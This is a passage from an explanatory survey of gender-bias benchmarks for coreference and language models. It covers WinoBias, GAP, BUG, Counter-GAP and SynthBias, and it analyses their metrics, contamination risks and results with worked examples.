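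*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) adapted Winogender by keeping only the templates in which the pronoun refers to the occupation and replacing the pronoun with a blank. It then correlated the models' pronoun preferences with employment shares. A correlation of 1 means that a model reproduces the labour market, while 0 can mean that it gives "he" and "she" equal probability on average or that it mostly uses neutral pronouns. Some prompts also included an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Because the blank has no correct answer, interpreting the results requires a judgment about which correlation is desirable.

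### GPT-4 and the published answers

AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested two OpenAI models on WinoBias's Type 1 sentences, which require knowledge of the world. In one, a lawyer hired an assistant because he or she "needed help with many pending cases". Kapoor and Narayanan added the question "Who needed help with many pending cases?" and told the models to answer in one word.

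| Model | Errors, pro-stereotypical | Errors, anti-stereotypical | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% | 22 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% | 18 | 3.2 |

GPT-4 looks slightly less biased when measured by the difference in error rates, but slightly more biased when measured by their ratio. The difference is the number of extra errors the anti-stereotypical pronoun causes per 100 sentences, which matters more to someone using the model. The ratio can grow even while errors of both kinds become rarer. Kapoor and Narayanan note that requiring one-word answers may have increased the bias, because the models couldn't reply that a sentence was unclear.

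They also think both models were probably trained on all of WinoBias. Training on test data is called contamination. Their evidence is circumstantial. WinoBias is in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and data, and OpenAI is known to train on public repositories. That makes exposure likely, but it doesn't show that the models memorized the sentences. The evidence would be stronger if a model could finish a published sentence from its first half, or did much better on published sentences than on new ones of equal difficulty.

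Contamination should make a model look less biased than it is. The published files mark the correct answer for both pronouns, so a model that had memorised them would get both versions right and have no gap. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's 18-point gap. Kapoor and Narayanan say they couldn't have told whether a gap of zero came from memorisation or from a real improvement, and they call for private test sets. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* still found a gap in all five of its models, so WinoBias remains useful.

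Other researchers avoid the problem by writing new sentences. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024), for example, used role-specific sentences that were unlikely to be in the training data. Invented job titles would help too, but only partly if the templates are old. A model that has memorized who was "overwhelmed with clients" in the sentence about the physician and the secretary can give the same answer about a morvist. The morvist sentences about thanking someone for help have this weakness, because their clue comes from a well-known Winograd schema. A model could resolve them from memory, which would make the stated share seem to matter less than it does in unfamiliar text.

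### Fifteen new ambiguous sentences

Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun also suspected contamination, so they wrote 15 new sentences for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. Each mentions one job people associate with men and one they associate with women, and the pronoun could refer to either person. In one, a doctor phones a nurse "because she was late for the morning shift", and the question is who was late.

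The researchers swapped the pronoun and the order of the jobs, which makes four versions of each sentence. The answers to all four reveal how a model chooses:

| Version | Always picks the subject | Always picks the object | Always picks the junior person | Follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phoned nurse, "she" | doctor | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "she" | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
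| Doctor phoned nurse, "he" | doctor | nurse | nurse | doctor |
| Nurse phoned doctor, "he" | nurse | doctor | nurse | doctor |

Four models from 2023 answered each of the 60 questions three times. On average, they were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". They mentioned that the pronoun was ambiguous only 5% of the time. When asked whether it could refer to the other person instead, three models usually answered yes, but the fourth answered no 72% of the time.

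As a control, the researchers added gendered names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor, because she was late for the morning shift". The names show who the pronoun refers to, and in half the sentences they go against the stereotype. The models got 97% to 99% of these right, so they could follow the sentences and set the stereotype aside when the text contradicted it. But a name is a very strong clue, and GPT-4's errors on WinoBias show that a stereotype could still override a weaker clue.

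The models' explanations were unreliable. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. A model said "he" was the professor because that was "the closest noun", then gave the same reason for saying "she" was the teaching assistant.

Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models amplify stereotypes about women, because the models chose men's jobs for "she" less often than expected from either people's ratings or employment figures. Asking for a single answer may explain part of this gap, since it can turn a mild preference into a constant choice, as with the coreference systems that never linked "she" to "manager". The language models gave the same answer in all three runs 90% of the time.

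### When a language model writes the test

Fifteen sentences cover few jobs and situations, and writing thousands by hand is slow. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write Winogenerated, a set about 50 times the size of Winogender. People then checked the results.

In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write SynthBias, which covers the same 40 occupations as WinoBias but has 31,756 sentences, about ten times as many. Only four sentences in WinoBias mention both a nurse and a physician.

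SynthBias also separates sentences that people find ambiguous from sentences they can resolve. Wang and colleagues point out that Type 1 of WinoBias mixes sentences that have a clear clue with others that have hardly any. When a mechanic gives a clerk a present "because it was his birthday", "his" obviously refers to the clerk, but when a developer argues with a designer because "she did not like the design", "she" could be either of them.

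The researchers had GPT-4o write sentences about pairs of jobs, one held mostly by men and one mostly by women. They skipped pairs such as salesperson and editor, whose shares of women were within 10 percentage points of each other. For each remaining pair, GPT-4o received a definition of the kind of sentence wanted, three good examples, three bad ones and a list of rules, such as placing the pronoun after both jobs. A program then removed sentences that broke the rules, which left 20,178.

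Between four and ten people who had passed an entrance test judged whether each of these sentences made sense and whether the pronoun could refer to each of the two people in it. A sentence counted as ambiguous if at least 75% of the judges said yes for both people, and as unambiguous if at least 75% said yes for one and fewer than 25% for the other. This left 7,066 ambiguous and 8,812 unambiguous sentences, about 21% fewer than had passed the program's check. The researchers then doubled the total by adding a copy of each sentence with the other pronoun.

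The judges saw each sentence with only one pronoun because the copies came last, and a pronoun that fits a stereotype can make a sentence seem clearer than it is. In one supposedly unambiguous sentence, a physician and a nurse discuss a patient's condition "before he made a decision", and the answer key gives the physician. When the pronoun was "she", a model gave the nurse 83.8%, which counted as an error, but many readers would say either person could have decided. The instructions to GPT-4o included a very similar sentence, about a doctor, a nurse and a prescription, as a good example of ambiguity.

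A test that a model writes can also reflect the model's habits. The paper prints nine unambiguous sentences chosen at random. In eight of them the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second, so a program that always picked that person would do very well, as it would on WinoBias's Type 2 sentences. Six of the nine are about someone praising, thanking or appreciating a colleague. Nine sentences are a small sample, and the instructions probably caused some of the pattern, since they discouraged using the pronoun as a subject. But people who judge one sentence at a time can't notice a habit that shows only across thousands of sentences. Checking for such habits requires counting how often the pronoun refers to the person mentioned second, and how often GPT-4o gives each situation to each job.

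### A score that includes confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a fairness score, UCerF, that takes account of how confident a model is as well as whether it is right. The model completes a phrase such as "The pronoun 'her' refers to the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two jobs. If these are rescaled to p and 1 − p, the model's uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

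perplexity = 2^H

Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of one job and 2 when it gives both the same probability. Certainty is 2 minus the perplexity, so it runs from 0 to 1. A right answer scores plus the certainty and a wrong answer scores minus the certainty. For a pair of sentences that differ only in the pronoun,

fairness = 1 − |score with "he" − score with "she"| / 2

A model's overall result is the average over all pairs. Here are two pairs from Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023:

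| Sentence | Right answer | Pronoun | Physician | Nurse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse handed [pronoun] the medical records | physician | him | 60.2% | 13.9% | +0.378 |
| | | her | 28.0% | 39.2% | −0.028 |
| The physician complimented the nurse on [pronoun] thoroughness | nurse | her | 1.7% | 83.0% | +0.897 |
| | | his | 37.1% | 38.6% | 0.000 |

In the first row, the physician's rescaled probability is 60.2 / (60.2 + 13.9) = 0.81. That gives a perplexity of 1.62 and a certainty of about 0.38. The fairness of the two pairs is

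records: 1 − (0.378 + 0.028) / 2 = 0.797

thoroughness: 1 − (0.897 − 0.000) / 2 = 0.552

Judged by errors alone, only the first pair shows bias. By UCerF, however, the second pair is less fair, because changing "her" to "his" took the model from near certainty to roughly even odds. If the model sampled its answers, it would often get the "his" version wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested ten open models. These are five of them, on WinoBias's Type 2 sentences and the unambiguous half of SynthBias:

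| Model | Accuracy, WinoBias | Accuracy, SynthBias | Fairness, WinoBias | Fairness, SynthBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 96.8% | 86.4% | 0.924 | 0.784 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 92.6% | 85.1% | 0.840 | 0.749 |
| Falcon-40B | 87.7% | 84.0% | 0.835 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 79.9% | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| Pythia-1B | 74.6% | 64.5% | 0.808 | 0.815 |

All ten models were less accurate on SynthBias than on WinoBias. They may have memorised WinoBias answers, or the SynthBias sentences may be harder or more often flawed. Pythia-1B, the smallest model, lost about as much accuracy as Llama-3-70B, the largest. Small models usually memorise less, so the SynthBias sentences are probably the main reason for the drop.

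Pythia-1B was the least accurate model on SynthBias and also the fairest, because it seldom gave either person a high probability. A model that always gave both people 50% would have perfect fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest multiplying fairness by accuracy, which gives Pythia-1B 0.53 and Llama-3-70B 0.68. The fairness score also ignores the direction of differences, so it can't show whether they follow stereotypes.

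The metric has a more serious fault on ambiguous sentences. These have no right answer, so the formula counts certainty as positive whichever person the model picks. A model that is completely certain that "he" means the physician and that "she" means the nurse scores +1 both times and gets a perfect fairness score of 1, although this is the stereotyping that Kotek and colleagues set out to detect. Mistral-7B ranked first for fairness on WinoBias's Type 1 sentences, which Wang and colleagues treat as ambiguous, and it was also the most certain of the ten models there. Its ranking may show only that its certainty was about the same with either pronoun.

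### Calibration by pronoun

Sabir and colleagues studied a different property of confidence, called calibration. A model is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers group predictions by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = the sum over all groups of (n_g / n) × |share right − average confidence|

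Here n_g is the number of predictions in a group and n is the total. If a model's average confidence in a group is 80% but its accuracy is 65%, that group's error is 0.15.

The models had to predict the pronoun in WinoBias's Type 2 sentences, a task with no correct answer. Three people and an expert therefore labelled the more stereotypical version of each sentence, and a prediction counted as right if it matched the label. A low calibration error means that a model's confidence corresponds to how often it matches the stereotype, not that the model is fair. If the labels were evenly split between the two pronouns, the error would be near 0 both for a model that always gave each pronoun 50% and for one that reproduced every stereotype with complete confidence.

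| Model | Error, sentences labelled masculine | Error, sentences labelled feminine | Predictions matching the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.206 | 0.508 | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.197 | 0.559 | 66.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.067 | 0.895 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.130 | 0.596 | 63.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.215 | 0.502 | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.158 | 0.606 | 64.8% |

Sabir and colleagues conclude that most models are less reliable with feminine pronouns. A simpler explanation is that the models preferred masculine ones. A model that always picked the masculine pronoun with 90% confidence would be right on every sentence labelled masculine, for an error of 0.1, and wrong on every sentence labelled feminine, for an error of 0.9. It would match about half the labels. Gemma-2-9B's results are almost the same.

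Sabir and colleagues then adjusted the models' probabilities to fit the labels, which cut the calibration error by about two-thirds. The predictions also became more stereotypical. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions matched the labels 76.4% of the time after the adjustment, up from 61.1%. The researchers warn that better calibration does not remove bias.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WinoBias to test ways of reducing bias. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) replaces the pronoun with a blank and compares the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers. It also records the total probability of all other words. For Llama-3.2, one method brought the gap between the two answers close to zero but made the model much more likely to fill the blank with something else, damage that the gap alone would not have shown.

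Newer models may not all share the same bias. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They showed the models sentences that a child might write, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the writer's name, age and gender, which is not a coreference task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype more often for masculine sentences, for example by imagining a girl with the Superman figure. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant without the control sentences, which stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 went against the stereotype more often for feminine sentences, and Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude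 Fable 5, showed no significant difference.

*GenderBench* (2025), a broader collection of gender-bias tests, had found instead that 12 earlier models behaved much alike, regardless of size or developer. The studies used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If Bolzoni and Capraro's finding extends to pronouns, averaging bias gaps across models could hide large biases in opposite directions.

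## BUG, GAP and long answers: what natural text adds

Most of the sentences in the tests described so far were created only to test models. Natural text, which people wrote for some other purpose, is longer, more varied and closer to what systems process in use. It is also harder to control. A researcher can change only "he" to "she" in the paramedic template, but the same change in an encyclopedia article about a king makes the text false.

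### Finding real sentences by their grammar

Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, looked for natural sentences that resemble those in Winogender and WinoBias. They studied the templates and wrote 14 grammatical patterns, each linking a job title to a pronoun. One pattern matches a job title with a relative clause whose object is "himself" or "herself", such as "the officer who distinguished himself". A search program then found matching sentences in Wikipedia, medical abstracts and research papers on Covid-19.

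The researchers kept only sentences with one of 183 job titles, excluding words that already show gender, such as "princess". They used American employment figures to sort the sentences into 54,009 pro-stereotypical, 29,877 anti-stereotypical and 24,533 neutral ones. The resulting collection, BUG, has 108,419 sentences averaging 31 words, compared with 14 in the templates. About three quarters of its pronouns are masculine.

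Seventeen people checked about 1,700 of the sentences and judged the link between job and pronoun correct in 85%. In a sample of 200, the researchers found 30 errors. In 20 of these, the sentence matched a grammatical pattern but the pronoun referred to someone else. In "A physician who respects her autonomy", for example, "her" refers to the patient. If the last word were "job", "her" would refer to the physician, but the grammar would be the same, so a rule based on grammar alone can't separate the two cases.

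Such errors are probably more common in the anti-stereotypical part of BUG, because a pronoun that really refers to someone else is less likely to match the majority gender of the job. A system that correctly links "her" to the patient would be marked wrong on an "anti-stereotypical" sentence about a physician, and would look biased.

### What the 50% reduction means

Levy and colleagues tested only one coreference system, SpanBERT, on Gold BUG, the subset of BUG that people had checked. They then fine-tuned SpanBERT on the anti-stereotypical part of BUG, where relying on stereotypes gives wrong answers, and tested it again.

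| SpanBERT | Accuracy | "He" minus "she" (points) | Pro- minus anti-stereotypical (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 64.1% | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The gap fell from 6.0 to 2.9, which Levy and colleagues describe as an error reduction of more than 50%. But the system made slightly more errors in total, since its accuracy fell by a point.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gold BUG has 865 pro-stereotypical and 420 anti-stereotypical sentences, which gives the original gap a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Levy and colleagues call the test sentences held out, but they fine-tuned on 29,900 sentences, which matches the size of BUG's entire anti-stereotypical part, and Gold BUG is a sample from the same collection. If the 420 anti-stereotypical test sentences were in the training data, the system was trained on the answers to the sentences where it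 needed to improve.

The original gap of 6.0 points is smaller than the 13.5 that Levy and colleagues quote from the WinoBias experiments, and they suggest that SpanBERT's larger size may be the reason. But the 13.5 comes from an older neural system tested on Type 2 sentences. Because both the system and the sentences differ, the comparison can't show whether natural text produces smaller gaps than templates do.

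Part of the gap may not come from stereotypes at all. The counts for BUG as a whole suggest that very roughly 85% of its pro-stereotypical sentences have a masculine pronoun, compared with 65% of its anti-stereotypical ones. A system that ignored jobs but did 10 points better with "he" would then have a stereotype gap of

(0.85 − 0.65) × 10 = 2 points

The same problem can't arise in WinoBias, where "he" and "she" are about equally common in both conditions. Levy and colleagues also published a balanced subset of 25,844 sentences, but they report the coreference results for Gold BUG.

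BUG's patterns also always make the job title the correct antecedent. A system that linked every pronoun to the nearest job title would therefore do very well on BUG, but it would get many of the Winogender sentences wrong.

BUG adds variety. Over a third of its sentences contain more than one pronoun, and the distance between job and pronoun varies widely. As that distance grew, SpanBERT's accuracy fell towards chance, and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank. In a separate experiment on three translation programs, the stereotype gap was larger in sentences with more pronouns, an effect that templates with a single pronoun can't test.

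### Names instead of occupations

GAP does not test occupations. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues collected 4,454 Wikipedia passages that each contain a pronoun and two names of the same gender. In one, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's curling team and moves back to the town "where she had spent her junior days". Both are women, so the gender of "she" doesn't show which one is meant. Each name is judged right or wrong separately, which gives 8,908 pronoun-name pairs.

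The search found nine passages with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun, so the researchers selected equal numbers of each. Three people judged each passage. All three agreed on 73%, and two agreed on another 25%.

GAP's bias score is the F1 score for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 score for masculine ones, so 1 means equal performance. The last column gives the same ratio for pronouns that refer to named people in OntoNotes.

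| System | GAP, "he" | GAP, "she" | GAP ratio | OntoNotes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's rule-based system | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning (2015) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues (2016) | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues (2017) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

All four systems did worse with feminine pronouns than with masculine ones on GAP. But on OntoNotes, the rule-based system did better with feminine pronouns, and the system with the smallest gender difference on GAP had the largest. The OntoNotes test texts have only 104 groups of linked expressions with feminine pronouns, so a few articles about women could change these results a lot.

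### Why the passages about women were harder

Masculine and feminine passages can differ in difficulty even when a dataset has equal numbers of each. Webster and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's coverage of women differs from its coverage of men. Biographies of women mention marriage and divorce more often, for example, and many of the feminine pronouns in the search results referred to film and television characters.

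Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the test passages. Passages with a feminine pronoun contained 6.30 names on average, compared with 5.55 for those with a masculine pronoun. The correct name was also farther from the pronoun in the feminine passages. Its average rank, counting names outwards from the pronoun, was 2.32, compared with 1.86 in the masculine passages.

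As a result, even programs that make no use of gender appear biased. Picking a name at random gave an accuracy ratio of 0.849, and always picking the nearest name gave 0.776. Always picking the third-nearest name gave 1.347, an apparent bias in favour of women.

Swapping the genders would remove the difference, but it would spoil many Wikipedia passages by producing men who give birth or historical figures of the wrong gender. Kocijan and colleagues weighted the passages instead. If 60 feminine passages but only 30 masculine ones contained eight names, each masculine one could count double. Their method balances the number of names and the position of the correct one at the same time, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. With these weights, the random and nearest-name programs both scored 1.000.

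The weights made little difference to most of the 16 real coreference models. The ratio for SpanBERT (large) went from 0.94 to 0.93, so the number and position of names did not explain its lower accuracy on feminine pronouns, though other differences in content still could. Weighting can only correct for differences that someone has thought of and measured, whereas a minimal pair keeps everything but gender the same, including things no one has thought to measure.

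### Four versions of one passage

*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) uses natural text from fiction, so it can swap characters' genders without contradicting historical fact. Its passages come from 1,575 books, and each passage contains two masculine and two feminine names. In one passage, Tom is jealous because Julia prefers Herbert. When Maria mentions this, "he told her to mind her own business", where "he" refers to Tom.

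The researchers made three more versions of each passage. One swaps names within each gender, so that Herbert is jealous instead. The other two swap the men's names with the women's and change every gendered word to match, so that Maria or Julia is jealous and "she told him to mind his own business".

Paid workers then resolved the pronoun in all four versions. The researchers discarded all four if the answers differed between them or if any version made no sense. They also removed passages about real people and balanced the genders of the originals. Of 2,585 passages, 1,002 remained, which gives 4,008 versions.

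Xie and colleagues argue that averages can hide bias even when the passages match. Suppose a system gets these results:

| Passage | Two masculine versions | Two feminine versions |
|---|---|---|
| First | both right | both wrong |
| Second | both wrong | both right |

Its accuracy is 50% for each gender, because the two effects cancel out, as they could in the gender-swapped OntoNotes texts. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the versions of each passage:

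ΔI = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders

Inconsistency across genders is the share of masculine-feminine pairs in which the system gets one version right and the other wrong. Inconsistency within genders is the same share for pairs that differ only in which names go where. In the example, the first is 100% and the second is 0%, so ΔI is 100%.

| System | Accuracy, "he" minus "she" (points) | Inconsistent across genders | Inconsistent within genders | ΔI (points) |
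|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 3.6 | 20.8% | 16.0% | 4.8 |
| BERT (large) | 0.5 | 12.6% | 10.3% | 2.3 |
| SpanBERT (base) | 2.3 | 13.6% | 11.1% | 2.5 |
| SpanBERT (large) | 1.9 | 7.5% | 6.0% | 1.5 |

For BERT (large), the difference in accuracy is not significant, but ΔI is significant. Most of the inconsistency is unrelated to gender. Exchanging Tom with Herbert changed whether the system was right almost as often as exchanging men with women did. Without the same-gender versions, a researcher would have attributed all of the inconsistency to gender.

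The two measures are on different scales. Suppose that, depending on the names, a system is right with probability p in the masculine versions of a passage and q in the feminine ones. If the results for different versions are independent, the expected value of ΔI for that passage is

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

BERT (large)'s 2.3% therefore corresponds to a typical gap of √0.023, or about 15 points, within a passage. Its average gap was only 0.5 points, so gaps in opposite directions must have mostly cancelled out.

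The independence assumption is rough. A system that always chose Tom over Herbert and Julia over Maria would be right in exactly one version for each gender. Its inconsistency would be 50% across genders and 100% within them, so its ΔI would be −50. Preferences for particular names can therefore hide a gender bias, and a ΔI of zero is weak evidence that there is none.

Counter-GAP also shows how much the choice of text matters. SpanBERT (large) was 5.3 points more accurate with "he" than with "she" on GAP, but 3.2 points less accurate with "he" on the original fiction passages. The 3.2-point gap could be chance, since its margin of error is about 5 points, but the 8.5-point difference between the two collections probably isn't. On the matched versions, the system was 1.9 points more accurate with "he".

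Matching makes the test less realistic. Fewer than 40% of the passages remained, and a story that depends on its characters' genders is unlikely to be among them. About half of the passages come from old books. The test also uses names rather than jobs, so it can't show whether a system links "she" to secretaries.

Xie and colleagues also used Counter-GAP to test two remedies. Training on gender-swapped text with anonymised names, as in the WinoBias experiments, only reduced SpanBERT (large)'s ΔI from 1.50 to 1.45. Swapping masculine and feminine names in the training text, instead of anonymising them, reduced it to 0.15. The WinoBias remedy also replaced word embeddings and was used on a different system, so the results don't contradict each other, but a method that closes the gap for job titles may do little for names.

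### Removing gender cues from real text

Another way to study gender in natural text is to remove it. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, collected Wikipedia passages with one pronoun to resolve and two names, which could be of different genders. They then hid four kinds of cue, separately and together:

| Cue | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | she | they, xey or ze |
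| Name | Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt | M. Booth |
| Gendered noun | sister | sibling |
| Title | Mrs. | removed |

Both people and systems resolved the pronoun less accurately when its gender was hidden. Hiding the names also made a significant difference for people, but hiding gendered nouns or titles did not. Only 3% of the passages contained a title, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect of titles. The five coreference systems showed much the same pattern as people but were less accurate throughout.

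Cao and Daumé conclude that people rely heavily on gender, especially on social stereotypes. Their strongest evidence for stereotypes should come from comparing passages with all four cues hidden to passages with only the pronoun restored. In the second set, nothing explicit shows either person's gender, so "she" can help only if the reader associates something else in the passage with women.

But restoring "she" also replaces an unfamiliar or ambiguous word with a familiar one, since many readers have never seen "xey" and "they" can be plural. Some of the lost accuracy could come from this unfamiliarity or ambiguity rather than from missing gender information. Using "she" to choose between two people may also be reasonable if their names have different genders. A drop in accuracy shows that a cue was useful, but doesn't by itself show that anyone used it unfairly.

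### Text by and about trans people

Templates usually assume that each person has one gender and keeps one pronoun. These assumptions don't always hold in Cao and Daumé's second collection, GICoref, which contains 95 documents by and about trans people. The documents come from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Some people change their name or pronoun partway through a document, and others are called by the wrong name or pronoun. "They" accounts for 35% of the pronouns, and neopronouns account for 18%.

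The best of the five systems reached an F1 score of 34.3%. Stanford's neural system scored 34.2%, compared with about 60% on OntoNotes. Genre may explain part of that difference, since fan fiction is unlike the news and conversation such systems train on.

Cao and Daumé checked whether the systems recognised each pronoun as referring to something, regardless of whom they linked it to. The systems found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", about 90% of "they" and only about 13% of the neopronouns. Two systems never found a neopronoun, and LingMess had much the same problem with "xe" on WinoPron.

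A collection like this can't provide minimal pairs. If an article refers to a person as "he" in the first half and "she" in the second, changing the pronouns would remove what the text is meant to test. The longer version of the study, *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2021), looks more broadly at where such assumptions can enter the making of a coreference system.

### Whether short tests predict longer answers

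BUG, GAP and the other collections test how systems read. People also use language models to write, and a model writing about a fictional nurse usually has to choose a name and a pronoun. *Bias in Language Models* examines whether a short test predicts those choices. It proposes RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluations and compares them with what it calls a "trick test".

The short test gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine next words. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a description of a typical user of a product, or a short text for someone learning English. All of them use the 40 occupations from WinoBias.

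For each occupation, let m and f be the shares of masculine and feminine results. Let s be the share that matches the occupation's majority gender, and a the share that doesn't. The three scores are:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

A model can easily favour women overall and also follow the stereotype. Suppose it treats 99% of nurses and 40% of carpenters as women. Its skew is (−0.98 + 0.20) / 2 = −0.39, which is towards women, and its stereotype score is (0.98 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.59, which is in the direction of the stereotype.

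The table shows the rank correlation between the short test's ranking of seven models and their ranking on each longer task. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Among the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the short test identified the least biased model in three of nine comparisons, as often as random guessing would.

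These numbers are no reason to trust the short test, but they don't rule out that it is useful. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The short test is also unusual because English sentences rarely begin with "accountant is", and its scores varied more than those of the longer tasks when the researchers reworded the prompts. It doesn't involve coreference, so a coreference test with correct answers, such as Winogender, might be a better or worse predictor.

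Results on one longer task did not predict results on the others well. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user descriptions, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between user descriptions and exercises. If these figures are roughly right, no single test could predict results on all three. The researchers recommend testing a model on the task it will be used for. They also say their tasks only approximate real use, because they didn't study actual users or any effects on them.

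### More women in the same order

In the older account of gender bias in language models, models learn to predict men because training texts mention them more often, and later training to make the models helpful and inoffensive may correct or overcorrect this.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, provide evidence that seems to fit. They had ten models each write the openings of 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. GPT-2 XL, which was released before such later training became common, made 82% of its main characters men.

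Many jobs had a majority of women in the stories, but the jobs that people think of as men's still tended to have the highest shares of men. For all ten models, the ranking of jobs by share of men agreed more closely with people's ratings of how masculine the jobs seem than with employment figures.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the later training caused the shift towards women. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. That would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after the later training.

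Gadhia and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training. The rise in female characters at each stage after pretraining supports Chen and colleagues' explanation. But for nearly all of 84 occupations, the pretrained model's share of female characters was already higher than the share of women in the American workforce.

Later training can therefore strengthen a lean towards women that already existed. The finding also makes it risky to infer a model's bias from how often its training text mentions men and women. A model may have learned which gender is usual in a particular kind of writing, such as an inspiring profile of a worker, as well as which is more common overall. Recent pretraining text may also include stories that earlier chatbots wrote. The study didn't test either explanation.

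The prompt may also have made women more likely to appear in the stories, because it mentioned gender explicitly. It asked for a narrative about someone's competencies, aspirations and challenges and told the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". The model used to classify gender in each story was right 90.5% of the time when Gadhia and colleagues checked it on stories with a stated gender. The results cover one model with 7 billion parameters, in English.

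Across the four versions of OLMo 3, the odds of a female character were about 8 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists. OLMo 3 both favoured women and followed stereotypes, like the made-up model with many female carpenters and even more female nurses.

The lean towards women doesn't extend to everything OLMo 3 writes, since the talking animals to which it gave a gender were mostly masculine.
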